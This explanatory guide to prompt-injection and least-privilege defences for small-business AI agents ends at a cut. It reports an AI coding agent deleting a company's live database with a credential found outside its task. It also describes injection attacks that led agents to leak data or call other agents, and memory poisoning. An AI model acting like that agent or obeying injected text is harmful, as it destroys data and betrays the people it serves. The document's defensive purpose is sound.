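Noma reported the flaw on 28 July. Salesforce took back the domain and, from 8 September, blocked Agentforce from sending output to any web address outside a trusted list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described the list as a control against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability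 in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* quotes Salesforce calling prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". The repair removed the outbound channel, but Salesforce did not claim that its agents would now ignore a stranger's instructions.

Noma demonstrated the leak in its own test and described what an attacker could have taken, but reported no actual theft. The attack still matters for the shop because the employee's request is what someone would ask of a reply drafter, and the data left without anyone sending an email. An owner who buys a drafter or search assistant should ask the vendor whether its answers can load outside images and who updates the list of permitted domains.

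### Deletion, refunds and a disputed diagram

An agent can do serious harm without an outbound channel. If the shop's agent can read the inbox and delete customer records, a stranger's email could make it wipe the database, even if the agent can't send anything. The Rule of Two covers this case because the agent has all three of Meta's properties, but the lethal trifecta doesn't, because nobody steals any data.

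A list of trusted web addresses can't stop an agent from cancelling an order, so Salesforce needed a separate measure for actions of this kind. According to its *Security Advisories*, the company changed its standard agent actions in August 2025 to require a person's confirmation before an agent cancels an order, resets a password or updates a customer's contact details. It gave the risk of prompt injection as the reason.

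Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised Meta for covering changes of state but objected to its diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison argued that untrusted input and the power to change state can together cause harm even if the agent sees no private data. The Meta security researcher Mick Ayzenberg replied that property B also covers any sensitive system. An agent without B may change state and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

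The reply deals with refunds, because a payment account is a sensitive system. But it also makes B and C overlap, since any change that matters to the shop happens in a system that also matters to it. AC is then available only to agents whose actions have no serious consequences. BC isn't available to an agent that reads customer email, because the shop can't choose who writes to it. That leaves AB, which lets the agent read customers' messages and records but requires something outside the model to control what it sends and changes.

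Passing the rule doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes either. An agent that reads only the shop's own price list and updates the website passes as BC but can still misplace a decimal point and offer a $900 sofa for $90. Meta acknowledges this and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs.

### Internal documents with outside text in them

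A price list is trusted content only if employees wrote all of it. If someone pasted in descriptions from a supplier's catalogue, the supplier can influence the agent, and so can anyone who has tampered with the catalogue. The same goes for meeting notes that quote a customer, or a spreadsheet exported from a web form.

Meta's example of a BC agent writes and runs code inside a large company, and developers filter everything it reads by author. A firm of 15 people rarely has such detailed records of authorship, so it is safer to assume that an agent reads untrusted input (A) unless the source is very simple, such as a table of opening hours that one employee maintains.

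Counting by session can also miss outside text that an earlier session saved. If the agent has copied a sentence from a customer's email into the customer record, a later session that opens the record without access to the inbox looks like BC, even though the customer's sentence is in its context. A fresh session removes old instructions only if no outside text carries over through notes, files or the agent's memory.

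### When customer service seems to need all three

To give a useful reply about a late sofa, an agent has to read a stranger's email, look up a private order record and send a message outside the business. If both rules banned this combination outright, they would ban most automated customer service. Meta admits that some popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule, particularly background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

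The shop could split the work so that the model that reads strangers' emails has no tools, or it could narrow what the agent can reach. The second option shows a limit of both rules, which depend only on whether a property is present. Suppose an agent can open only the order that belongs to the sender's verified address, reply only to that address and refund at most $50 to the original card. It still has all three properties, but a full hijack would cost at most $50 per order and show the customer only their own data. The same hijack of the full refund agent could expose 40,000 people's data.

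A fixed program that checks the address, card and amount before each refund might count as Meta's "reliable means of validation", and nobody would then have to approve each refund. A second language model that reviews the first is harder to accept, because an attacker may be able to mislead both. Meta treats AI overseers as a subject for further research and still prefers conventional software limits and human approval. It also warns that a person may confirm a request without reading it, in which case the agent would formally pass the test while still having all three properties.

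Meta presents the Rule of Two as a stopgap, so better models may eventually make it unnecessary. With the best current models, the remaining risk may already be acceptable for the narrow agent with a $50 limit, but not for an agent that can reach every customer record. Willison still used the trifecta as a warning in 2026.

### Whether customer data belongs in agents at all

Six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US gave stricter advice in May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the other five, tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to grant an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data. A database of 40,000 names, addresses and purchases is hard to call non-sensitive, so on a plain reading the advice rules out the search assistant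 and the reply drafter as well as the refund agent.

The agencies' main reason is uncertainty. Agents may behave in ways their developers did not foresee, existing tests only partly reflect real working conditions, and security standards are immature. Long, repetitive logs also make it hard to find out what went wrong. Until this improves, the agencies want organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

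One of their invented scenarios is close to the shop's situation. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up customer accounts, then adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the agent checked only at the start, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An owner could misapply both the trifecta and the Rule of Two here by testing each agent separately. If several agents trust one another's output, each may pass alone while the group has every dangerous property, so the owner has to test connected agents as one.

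Other guidance accepts agents in this kind of work if the business controls them. The Cyber Readiness Institute's guide for small firms gives an agent that emails customers about late shipments as an ordinary example. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), written for large companies by a firm that sells agents, tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted limits. The argument for this approach is that much of a small firm's repetitive work involves customer data, and that limiting access can make the worst outcome tolerable even if the model stays unpredictable.

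The two positions are closer than the agencies' main recommendation suggests. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and a gradual increase in access, which would hardly be necessary if agents only did trivial tasks. And they wrote their guidance not only for industry but also for governments and critical infrastructure, where a failure can do far more harm than a mistaken refund. For the shop, the agencies' reasons count heavily against the full refund agent, whose errors can be irreversible and affect every customer, but less against a drafter that opens one order at a time and can't send anything.

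The shop can estimate how much staff time it would lose by following the stricter reading. Suppose 120 of its 200 daily emails concern a particular order, and an employee needs four minutes to answer each by hand (all figures here are illustrative). That is eight hours a day. If checking and sending a draft takes a minute and a half, the drafter cuts the work to three hours. A shop that keeps agents away from customer data gives up those five saved hours, though it can still use an agent for product descriptions or questions about the catalogue. Letting the full refund agent act unsupervised would save at most three hours more than the drafter.

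The agencies also advise organisations to look for alternatives to an agent, including getting rid of the repetitive task. If half of the 120 emails ask where an order is, a tracking link in the dispatch email could answer most of them without a language model. Simple refunds could go through a web form, with fixed rules that check the order number, the returns period and the amount. If the tracking link removed all 60 emails, the drafter would save two and a half hours a day instead of five, and the full agent would save at most another hour and a half. The owner may then reasonably decide that the shop doesn't need an agent with access to customer data.

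## Context separation

Context separation means keeping apart, by design, texts and data that should not influence or reach one another. It limits what a hijacked agent can read and which tools a stranger's words can reach, so the shop can keep some automation without relying on the model to resist every injection. In an agent that handles customer email, three separations matter:

- one customer's data from another's;
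- untrusted text from the component that holds tools;
- one task's memory from the next.

The words "by design" exclude a simpler measure that vendors often describe in similar terms. Many systems put markers around an email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but this relies on the model to keep the email separate from the shop's instructions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting, the marking method that Nasr and colleagues defeated with adaptive attacks, on 60 simulated tasks. The attack success rate fell from 37.8% to 27.6% with GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but rose from 11.9% to 14.9% with Llama 3.3 70B. These are older models, and the attacks followed a simple template.

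Markers take little effort to add and are worth having. To check whether a product also separates contexts, an owner can ask what happens if the model ignores all its instructions. If the contexts are separated, the model still can't access other customers' data, and the reading model still has no tools.

### Fixing the customer's identity outside the model

Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* describes an August 2026 test of three models. A developer built a small fake shop, gave an AI agent tools to look up and cancel orders, and asked it about a stranger's order. When the code did not check who owned the order, the most advanced model refused every request to cancel it but carried out every request to look it up. The title of the developer's write-up reports 100 lookups out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 5. A smaller open-weights model leaked the order less consistently.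 Once the code checked ownership, no model leaked anything, and customers could still see their own orders.

According to Pixelworx, a cancellation looks like something to refuse, while a lookup looks like the tool's ordinary job. An injection filter would not have helped, because "show me order 48214" is harmless when the order's owner writes it, and the model can't determine from the text whose order it is. The developer was testing their own product in an invented shop, so the exact leak rates may not carry over to other agents, but the fix doesn't depend on those rates.

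1. The customer logs in, and the program stores that customer's ID for the session.
2. The model sees a lookup tool with one field to fill in, the order number. The tool has no field for the customer.
3. When the model calls the tool, the program adds the stored ID and asks the database for an order with this number that also belongs to this customer.
4. If the order belongs to someone else, the database returns nothing.

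React SaaS Course's *The org-scoped getInvoiceStats tool* applies the same idea to invoices. The company's ID comes from the server's login check, so the model cannot supply a different one.

The developer of the August test, fissible, also publishes a demonstration shop called *verdict-storefront*. In one demonstration, a user signed in as Alice asks for an order that belongs to Bruno, and the lookup fails because the program looks only in Alice's records. Searches need the same restriction. In another demonstration, Alice asks for every order that contains a certain lamp, which both customers have bought. The program limits the search to Alice's orders before applying the model's filter, so it returns only her order. In the recorded run, the model then wrongly described that order as Bruno's, but it couldn't reveal anything about Bruno because it had no data about him.

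This kind of separation does not protect customers within their own accounts. According to the documentation for the checking tool, fissible's *verdict*, an injected instruction can still pick any record the customer is allowed to use. If a customer with two open orders forwards a message that contains hidden text, the agent might cancel the wrong order. A stricter version of the tool also has the program choose the order, for example by taking it from the page where the customer opened the chat.

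Customers are harder to identify by email because they don't log in to the business's system to send a message. A stranger can forge the visible sender address, so the program should first use the mail provider's check that the message came from the domain it names. The program can then match the address to a customer record.

An order number isn't proof of identity, and an agent that accepts it as proof will serve anyone who has seen it. On 11 October 2026, Elon Musk posted a screenshot of a Lego order with its number visible, though what happened next is uncertain. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk révèle involontairement ses données personnelles* (2026) reports that a YouTuber claimed to have used the number to ask Lego's assistant to cancel the order, and that other people said they had changed the delivery. The newspaper could not confirm any of this. 24sata's *YouTuber otkazao narudžbu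 LEGO seta Elona Muska* (2026) reports that the automated support said it had forwarded the cancellation request to a specialist team, and that Musk denied the order had been cancelled.

A business also needs to make sure that the identity check actually runs. Stack Overflow's *ai agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) discusses an attack in which a stranger used Meta's assistant to redirect a celebrity's account-recovery email. The assistant behaved as designed, but a separate part of the system never verified the email address as it should have. The article argues that many businesses never built such checks into their software because they relied on support staff to notice when a request looked wrong. An owner can test for this in a few minutes by writing to the agent from a private email address and asking about a colleague's order.

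Some genuine customers will fail the check. The agent will give no order details to a person who ordered from a work address and complains from a private one, or to someone who received the sofa as a gift. The shop can send them a login link or pass the message to an employee.

### A reader without tools

Even an agent that can see only one customer's orders may have tools that a stranger could misuse by sending it an email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a model has read untrusted input, the system around it must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to build agents on this principle, each of which restricts what the agent can do.

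The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two language models and an ordinary program. A quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted text. The privileged model can call tools but never receives that text. The program passes results between them, either as values it has checked or as named placeholders. With a placeholder, the privileged model can output an instruction such as "send the reply to ADDRESS_1" without receiving the address, and the program fills in the real value when it runs the tool.

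The furniture shop can use the version with checked values for refunds. Suppose the customer with the cracked side table adds a line to the email, dressed up as a notice from management, that tells the agent to refund $900 and send the customer list to an outside address. (The email and all figures are illustrative.)

1. The program gives the email to a reader, a model without tools or access to customer records.
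2. The reader fills in a form with an order number, an amount and one of six categories: delivery, damage, return, cancellation, product question or other.
3. The program checks the form. The order number must have five digits, the category must match one of the six exactly, and the amount must be a number below 1,000 with at most two decimals. If anything else appears, the email goes to an employee.
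4. The program looks up the order among those of the verified sender.
5. The refund agent receives the three values and selected facts about the order, such as the item, price and delivery date. It never sees the email.

The injection may well manipulate the reader, but the reader can't send the customer list because it has neither the list nor a way to send it. It also can't pass the request on through the form, which holds only three values. These have about 60 billion possible combinations, none of which is a sentence.

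In step 5, the program has to leave out the delivery note and gift message. Otherwise, a stranger could use them to send instructions to the refund agent without having to fool the reader.

### False values and free text

An attacker can still make the reader fill in the form with false values. The reader might enter "damage" for an undamaged table, or 900 as the amount for a table that cost $180. Both values have the right format, so the check in step 3 accepts them. The program has to compare the amount with the order before it pays.

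The shop's records can't expose every false value. If a customer says that a leg is cracked, the order record can't show whether that is true. But an attacker gains little by injecting such a claim, because an ordinary lie would have produced the same form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about a system that sorts files into invoices and other documents. At most, a malicious file can be wrongly classed as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake invoice. Separation reduces an injection to a false claim, which shops already have ways to handle.

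An injection is more troublesome when someone other than the customer wrote it. A customer may forward a message from a supposed delivery company, with hidden text that makes the reader model choose "cancellation". The sender is genuine, the order is theirs, and every field is valid, but the customer never asked to cancel. A short email asking the customer to confirm would catch this before the shop loses the sale.

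The design stops working if the owner adds a free-text field. Suppose the refund agent's decisions seem too rigid, so the owner has the reader add a two-sentence summary. A hijacked reader can now write that the leg is cracked and that management has already approved a $900 refund. The refund agent receives this from another part of the shop's own system, without the oddities that might have made the original email look suspicious. A length limit doesn't prevent this, because an instruction can fit in 80 characters.

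The owner can still have a summary as long as no model with tools reads it. The program could save it for the employee who reviews refunds, who should know that a stranger may have influenced the wording.

Replies also need free text. To write them, the shop can give the email and selected facts about that customer's order to a model without tools, and have the program send the result only to the verified sender. An injection could still make the reply promise a free sofa, but the reply couldn't contain anybody else's data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest another option, called context minimization. The system first turns the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message from the context before a model writes the answer. In their example, a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount gets only the current offers.

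### Plans made before the agent reads

A form works well for similar requests. Two other designs allow more varied work because the actions are chosen before any untrusted text arrives.

In plan-then-execute, the model receives a request from someone it is allowed to trust and writes a fixed list of tool calls. The software then makes only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

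The pattern does not protect against injections in the request itself. This is a problem for customer service, where the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text. If the agent reads the email before planning, an attacker can influence the plan, so the shop has to supply the plan instead. The owner can write down the permitted steps once for each of the six categories, such as "read order, read tracking status, draft reply" for a delivery question, so that the email only determines which list the agent follows.

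Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines a plan with a quarantined reader and tracks where data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

1. A privileged model sees the trusted request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short computer program to do the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs that program. When a step involves untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model and stores the answer where the privileged model can't read it.
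3. The interpreter records the source of each value and of everything computed from it.
4. Before each tool call, it can apply a policy to those sources. A policy for the shop might be that text taken from a customer's record may go only to that customer's address.

Outside text can still determine which of the planned branches the program takes. If the program issues a refund when someone reports damage by email and sends the returns policy otherwise, the sender can trigger the refund by claiming damage, but can't add a branch that exports the customer list.

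| Design | What outside text can no longer do | What it can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with fixed fields | Reach the model that has tools | Put a false value in a field | Unusual requests need an employee |
| Plan-then-execute | Add or change steps | Alter the content of a step, such as the body of an email | The agent can't react to surprises |
| CaMeL | Add steps, or move data against a policy | Choose among planned branches and alter permitted content | Specialist programming and fewer completed tasks |

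These guarantees depend on correct software. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect links between values, so it may treat a value as trusted even when an outsider has influenced it.

### How much security and how many finished tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues retested CaMeL in 2026 on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. That version has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, chat and travel, and the team ran 949 test cases with attacks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

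Most of that improvement came from two older models. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so it would have added almost no protection for a business using one of the strongest models on this test. The team warns that GPT-5.5's result doesn't show it is immune, because AgentDojo has no adaptive attackers. The argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. The experiments ran without any data policies, so they tested only whether outside text could change the agents' actions.

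On AssetOpsBench, a set of ordinary industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, the drop was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result, and the program had no branch for that step.

Li and colleagues chose tasks that make this weakness as visible as possible. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, whereas all 60 of theirs do. An agent on a shopping site might have to log in before it can pay, or fetch a one-time code from an email. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any task, although three of them completed 52% to 60% of the tasks without a defence. No attack succeeded with CaMeL either, but this is weak evidence of security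 because the agents completed no tasks.

Newer models might do better because they can anticipate more branches when they write the program. Still, the two benchmarks differ mainly in how predictable the work is, and an owner can judge that for a particular job without running tests. Late-delivery questions and standard returns each follow the same few steps every time. For such work, the shop loses little by fixing the steps in advance, and it can do so without CaMeL.

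### Several agents that act as one

Using two models does not by itself separate their contexts. In late 2025, Aaron Costello, a security researcher at AppOmni, tested the agents that companies can combine on ServiceNow, a platform for support tickets and other business processes. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, he wrote a line in a support ticket telling any AI agent that read it to email sensitive data from someone else's ticket.

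The first agent had a simple task, such as sorting the ticket into a category. It followed the instruction in the ticket and called on other agents, including one that could read customer records and another that could send email. These agents were built to carry out requests from other agents, so a stranger who could write a ticket could use all their tools. The agents also ran with the permissions of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator.

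ServiceNow told Costello that the system was operating "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello argues that customers should have to switch it on themselves, and that the only real fix is to put a person in the loop.

Peters-Gill and colleagues offer an alternative to Costello's fix. They reproduced the problem with three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent fetched the applicants from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent had the data summarised and put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, so it sent the Slack message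 and then the email.

The paper calls it boundary laundering when untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in the paper's AgentDojo tests worked this way. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can't secure a group of them if any tool returns untrusted text.

The repair gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The coordinating agent can write "send the recipient the attached content" in the instruction channel but must put the summary in the data channel. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded, and the share of completed AssetOpsBench tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The security proof covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, not groups in which any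 agent can call any other.

The shop's reader and refund agent pass this test because the reader can't call the refund agent or write to it freely. Instead, a program sends the refund agent three checked values. If a vendor advertises a "team of specialised agents", the owner should ask which agents can call which others, and whether they exchange sentences or fixed fields.

### Memory between tasks

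In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or malicious text into an agent's stored memory so that it affects later tasks. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that there may be nothing unusual to detect, either when the agent stores the text or when it acts on it weeks later.

An attacker can plant malicious entries in an agent's memory without direct access to it. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which did this using only ordinary queries and had an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate doesn't measure how often the attack led to a harmful action, because an entry does no harm until a later task retrieves it.

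At the shop, a customer might write in March that, "as agreed", the account needs no photos for damage claims. The agent saves this as a note. When the same person reports a broken lamp in April, the note looks like the shop's own decision. If the agent keeps one memory for all customers, the note might change how it treats other people's claims. A shared memory can also leak data, for example when the agent includes a detail from one customer's complaint in a reply to another.

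The simplest defence is to process each email in an empty context and switch off the agent's long-term memory. If the shop needs a history, the program can record it in fixed fields, such as the date, category, amount and outcome. It can also keep the customer's own words, as long as only the reader without tools sees them again. If a customer writes "as I said yesterday", the program gives the reader the whole email thread, and the reader returns a new form.

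Some products learn from past conversations to improve later answers, so switching this feature off may make answers somewhat worse. Before keeping it on, the owner should find out whether each customer's memory is separate and whether staff can read and delete entries. A vendor will have trouble proving that its memory is safe, because Chu found no benchmark for this kind of delayed attack in the 116 papers surveyed.

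### Versions for a no-code workflow tool

A firm without programmers can build the simpler designs in a workflow tool, which lets users assemble an automation from ready-made blocks. Workflow tools often have a plain AI block, which takes in text and returns text, and an agent block, which can also call tools. The reader has to be a plain AI block.

The easiest version sorts emails and sends standard replies. The AI block chooses one of the six categories, and the workflow sends the matching text an employee wrote in advance, perhaps with a link to the tracking page. Nothing from the email enters the reply. This is close to what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, which they apply to a furniture retailer's chatbot. The system turns away reasonable requests that nobody foresaw, so emails in the "other" category have to go to a person.

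For refunds, the shop can build the form described earlier.

1. A new email starts the workflow.
2. The AI block returns an order number, a category and an amount.
3. A filter block checks the format of each value and sends failures to an employee.
4. A lookup block searches for an order that matches both the order number and the sender's address. With the order number alone, it would repeat the leak in the August test.
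5. The workflow adds the result to a list of refunds for an employee to review.

At this point the owner may not need the refund agent. If fixed rules can decide what to do with three values and an order, a second model adds cost and risk without improving the decisions much.

The most likely mistake is inserting the email body into a later block, which is easy to do because workflow tools usually list every value from earlier steps in a menu. If a later agent block receives the body, perhaps to make its reply friendlier, the contexts are no longer separate, even though the workflow diagram looks the same. After each change, an employee should send two test emails, one asking about somebody else's order and one containing a harmless instruction, such as "put the word BANANA in your reply". If the reply contains the word, outside text is reaching a block that writes replies.

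Reports can use map-reduce, another of the patterns. To find out which products arrive damaged most often, the workflow runs the AI block once for each email and asks only whether that email reports damage. Ordinary software looks up the product in the order record and counts the answers. A malicious email can therefore falsify only its own answer, whereas it could distort the entire report if a model read all 1,400 of the week's emails together.

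### Requests that don't fit the form

Separation works badly when the right action depends on details nobody could list beforehand. Suppose a customer writes that the table has a cracked leg, two chairs came in the wrong colour, and they would keep one of the chairs if the shop could deliver a matching bench by Friday. The form has room for only one category and one amount. The shop could add fields, but the next message would need different ones, and a field for "anything else" would let free text through again.

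The model with tools also loses the chance to detect mismatches. A clerk who saw a photo of a broken lamp attached to a claim for a table would ask about it, but the refund agent receives only a valid order number and the word "damage". Peters-Gill and colleagues observed a similar failure on AssetOpsBench, where an agent that couldn't find the requested data returned data for a different machine or period, and the agent in charge continued without detecting the error.

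Some jobs consist almost entirely of following outside instructions. An agent that files damage claims on ten couriers' websites has to follow the instructions on each site, including steps that appear only after the first form. It can't do the job if it isn't allowed to act on what it reads. An owner who still wants to use an agent for this job has to limit the harm in other ways, such as giving the agent an account that can only file claims.

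The shop can send emails that don't fit the form to an employee, who answers them with the help of a model that drafts replies but has no tools. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of the 120 daily emails about orders fit the form and the other 30 take a minute and a half each with a draft. The employee then spends 45 minutes a day on those 30 emails.

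## Tool permissions and credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. For example, if an agent's account on a courier's website can only file damage claims, a misleading instruction on that site can at worst produce a false claim. Whereas context separation controls which tools text from outsiders can trigger, least privilege limits what those tools can do, so it also reduces the harm from the agent's own mistakes and from stolen credentials. A business owner can apply much of it from a settings page.

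### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP, a security non-profit, publishes a list of the main risks in software built on language models. Its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the opposite of this restraint. Excessive agency is the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused that output. OWASP traces it to three excesses, and the furniture shop could easily have all of them.

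*Excessive functionality* means the agent has tools its task doesn't require. Suppose the shop's owner tries out a newsletter plug-in, chooses another product and forgets to remove the plug-in. The customer-service agent can still use it to email all 40,000 customers.

*Excessive permissions* means that the agent has the right tool, but the tool's account can do more than the task requires. The shop's agent needs to look up orders, but its lookup tool connects to the database with an account that can also edit and delete them.

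An agent has *excessive autonomy* when it takes high-impact actions without anyone checking them first. For example, a customer might ask what it would cost to cancel a made-to-measure sofa, and the agent cancels the order. If cancelling orders is part of the agent's job, narrowing its access can't prevent this, so an employee has to approve cancellations.

A single restriction on an agent is sometimes enough to prevent an attack. In OWASP's example, an assistant that summarises a user's email has a plug-in that can also send messages, and a malicious email makes the assistant forward sensitive information to an attacker. A plug-in that can only read mail would prevent this, as would a login with read-only access or a rule that the user presses "send" on every message. OWASP also recommends logs and limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given time, but only to reduce the damage.

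Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP checked its experts' votes against incident records for the first time. It collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes still made up three quarters of each score, so the ranking mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the votes and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency.

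### A rule in the prompt and a right the account lacks

Instructing an agent never to delete customer records makes deletion less likely. If the agent's database account lacks permission to delete records, the database rejects any delete command the agent sends. Many owners treat the two safeguards as equivalent because the agent behaves the same way under either one in normal use.

Switching off a tool in the agent's settings gives only partial protection. The agent can no longer call that tool, but the tool's access key may still permit deletion, and an agent that can run code or open other files may find another way to use the key. OWASP therefore advises businesses to enforce permissions in the connected system rather than rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed.

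An employee can check whether the agent's permissions block deletions by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete a test record. If the deletion works, the ban on deleting records exists only in the prompt.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The founder described the incident on X the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

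1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing.
2. It ran into a login credential that didn't match, and chose to solve the problem by deleting a volume. A volume is a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a key that lets software give commands to another system. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
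4. The agent sent Railway a single deletion command. The token had authority over the whole account, and the volume contained the live customer data. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
5. The backups stored with the volume disappeared too. The most recent copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while PocketOS ran on the three-month-old copy.

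More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway's chief executive then contacted Crane, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

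Our information about the task, the mismatched credential, the token's original purpose and the safety rules in the agent's instructions comes from Crane's account. Railway has confirmed the command, the token's full access and the immediate deletion. Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote it afterwards, when asked to explain its actions, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

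Crane and Railway disagree on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the set-up process didn't make clear which one to choose (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane also believed that the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

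Customers had little reason to expect that rescue. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to API deletions. This protects whole volumes but not necessarily the data inside them. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a small education business that had erased its database's contents asked for the same rescue as PocketOS and was told that these were "two very different scenarios". An agent with permission to delete records can therefore still do permanent damage on a platform that delays volume deletion,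 unless the business has its own backups.

### The permissions that would have stopped it

Several limits would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse.

| Limit | Effect on the PocketOS deletion | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can open only the files for its task | It never finds the token | Somebody has to keep keys out of those files too |
| The token works only for domain changes | Railway refuses the command | Crane says Railway offered no such token |
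| The token works only in the staging environment | Railway refuses to touch live data | It can't change the domains of the live service |
| The token expires once the domain work is done | Railway refuses the command | It doesn't help if that work is continuous |
| A person confirms deletions outside the agent | The command waits | The person may confirm without reading |
| Railway delays deletion for 48 hours | Crane cancels the deletion | Somebody has to notice in time |

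The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists might not have prevented the deletion. They limit access to a workspace, a project or an environment, but he doesn't mention any that limit which actions an agent can take. If PocketOS needed the token for the domains of its live service, a token limited to that service could probably still have deleted its data.

The surest protection would have been to keep the token where the agent couldn't find it. PocketOS never deliberately gave the agent this token, so a list of the agent's approved tools would have looked harmless. An agent's real permissions include every key it can find. Before the furniture shop connects an agent to its shared drive, an employee should search the drive for passwords and keys, move them to a password manager that the agent can't open, and replace any that have been left exposed.

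### An account for each agent

The shop's agent should have its own account in each system. If it uses the owner's login, it can do everything the owner can, including adding users and changing the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The log will also show its actions as the owner's, and the owner can't revoke its access without changing their own password.

Two agents with different jobs need separate accounts. A shared account must have the permissions for both jobs, so an agent that only drafts replies would also be able to issue refunds.

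Even if an agent has its own account, it shouldn't use all of that account's rights for every customer. OWASP advises that when an agent acts for a particular user, the connected system should apply that user's limits. The shop's lookup tool does this by searching only the sender's orders.

An agent needs a credential to access an account. Many connections use OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users choose whether to let an app access their account. The account owner approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the app receives a token limited to them. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. If a token expires quickly, a thief can't use it for long. But many apps also hold a refresh token, which they use to get a new short-lived token whenever the old one expires. A thief who steals both can keep using the account until someone revokes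 them.

### Drift: 700 victims and no injection

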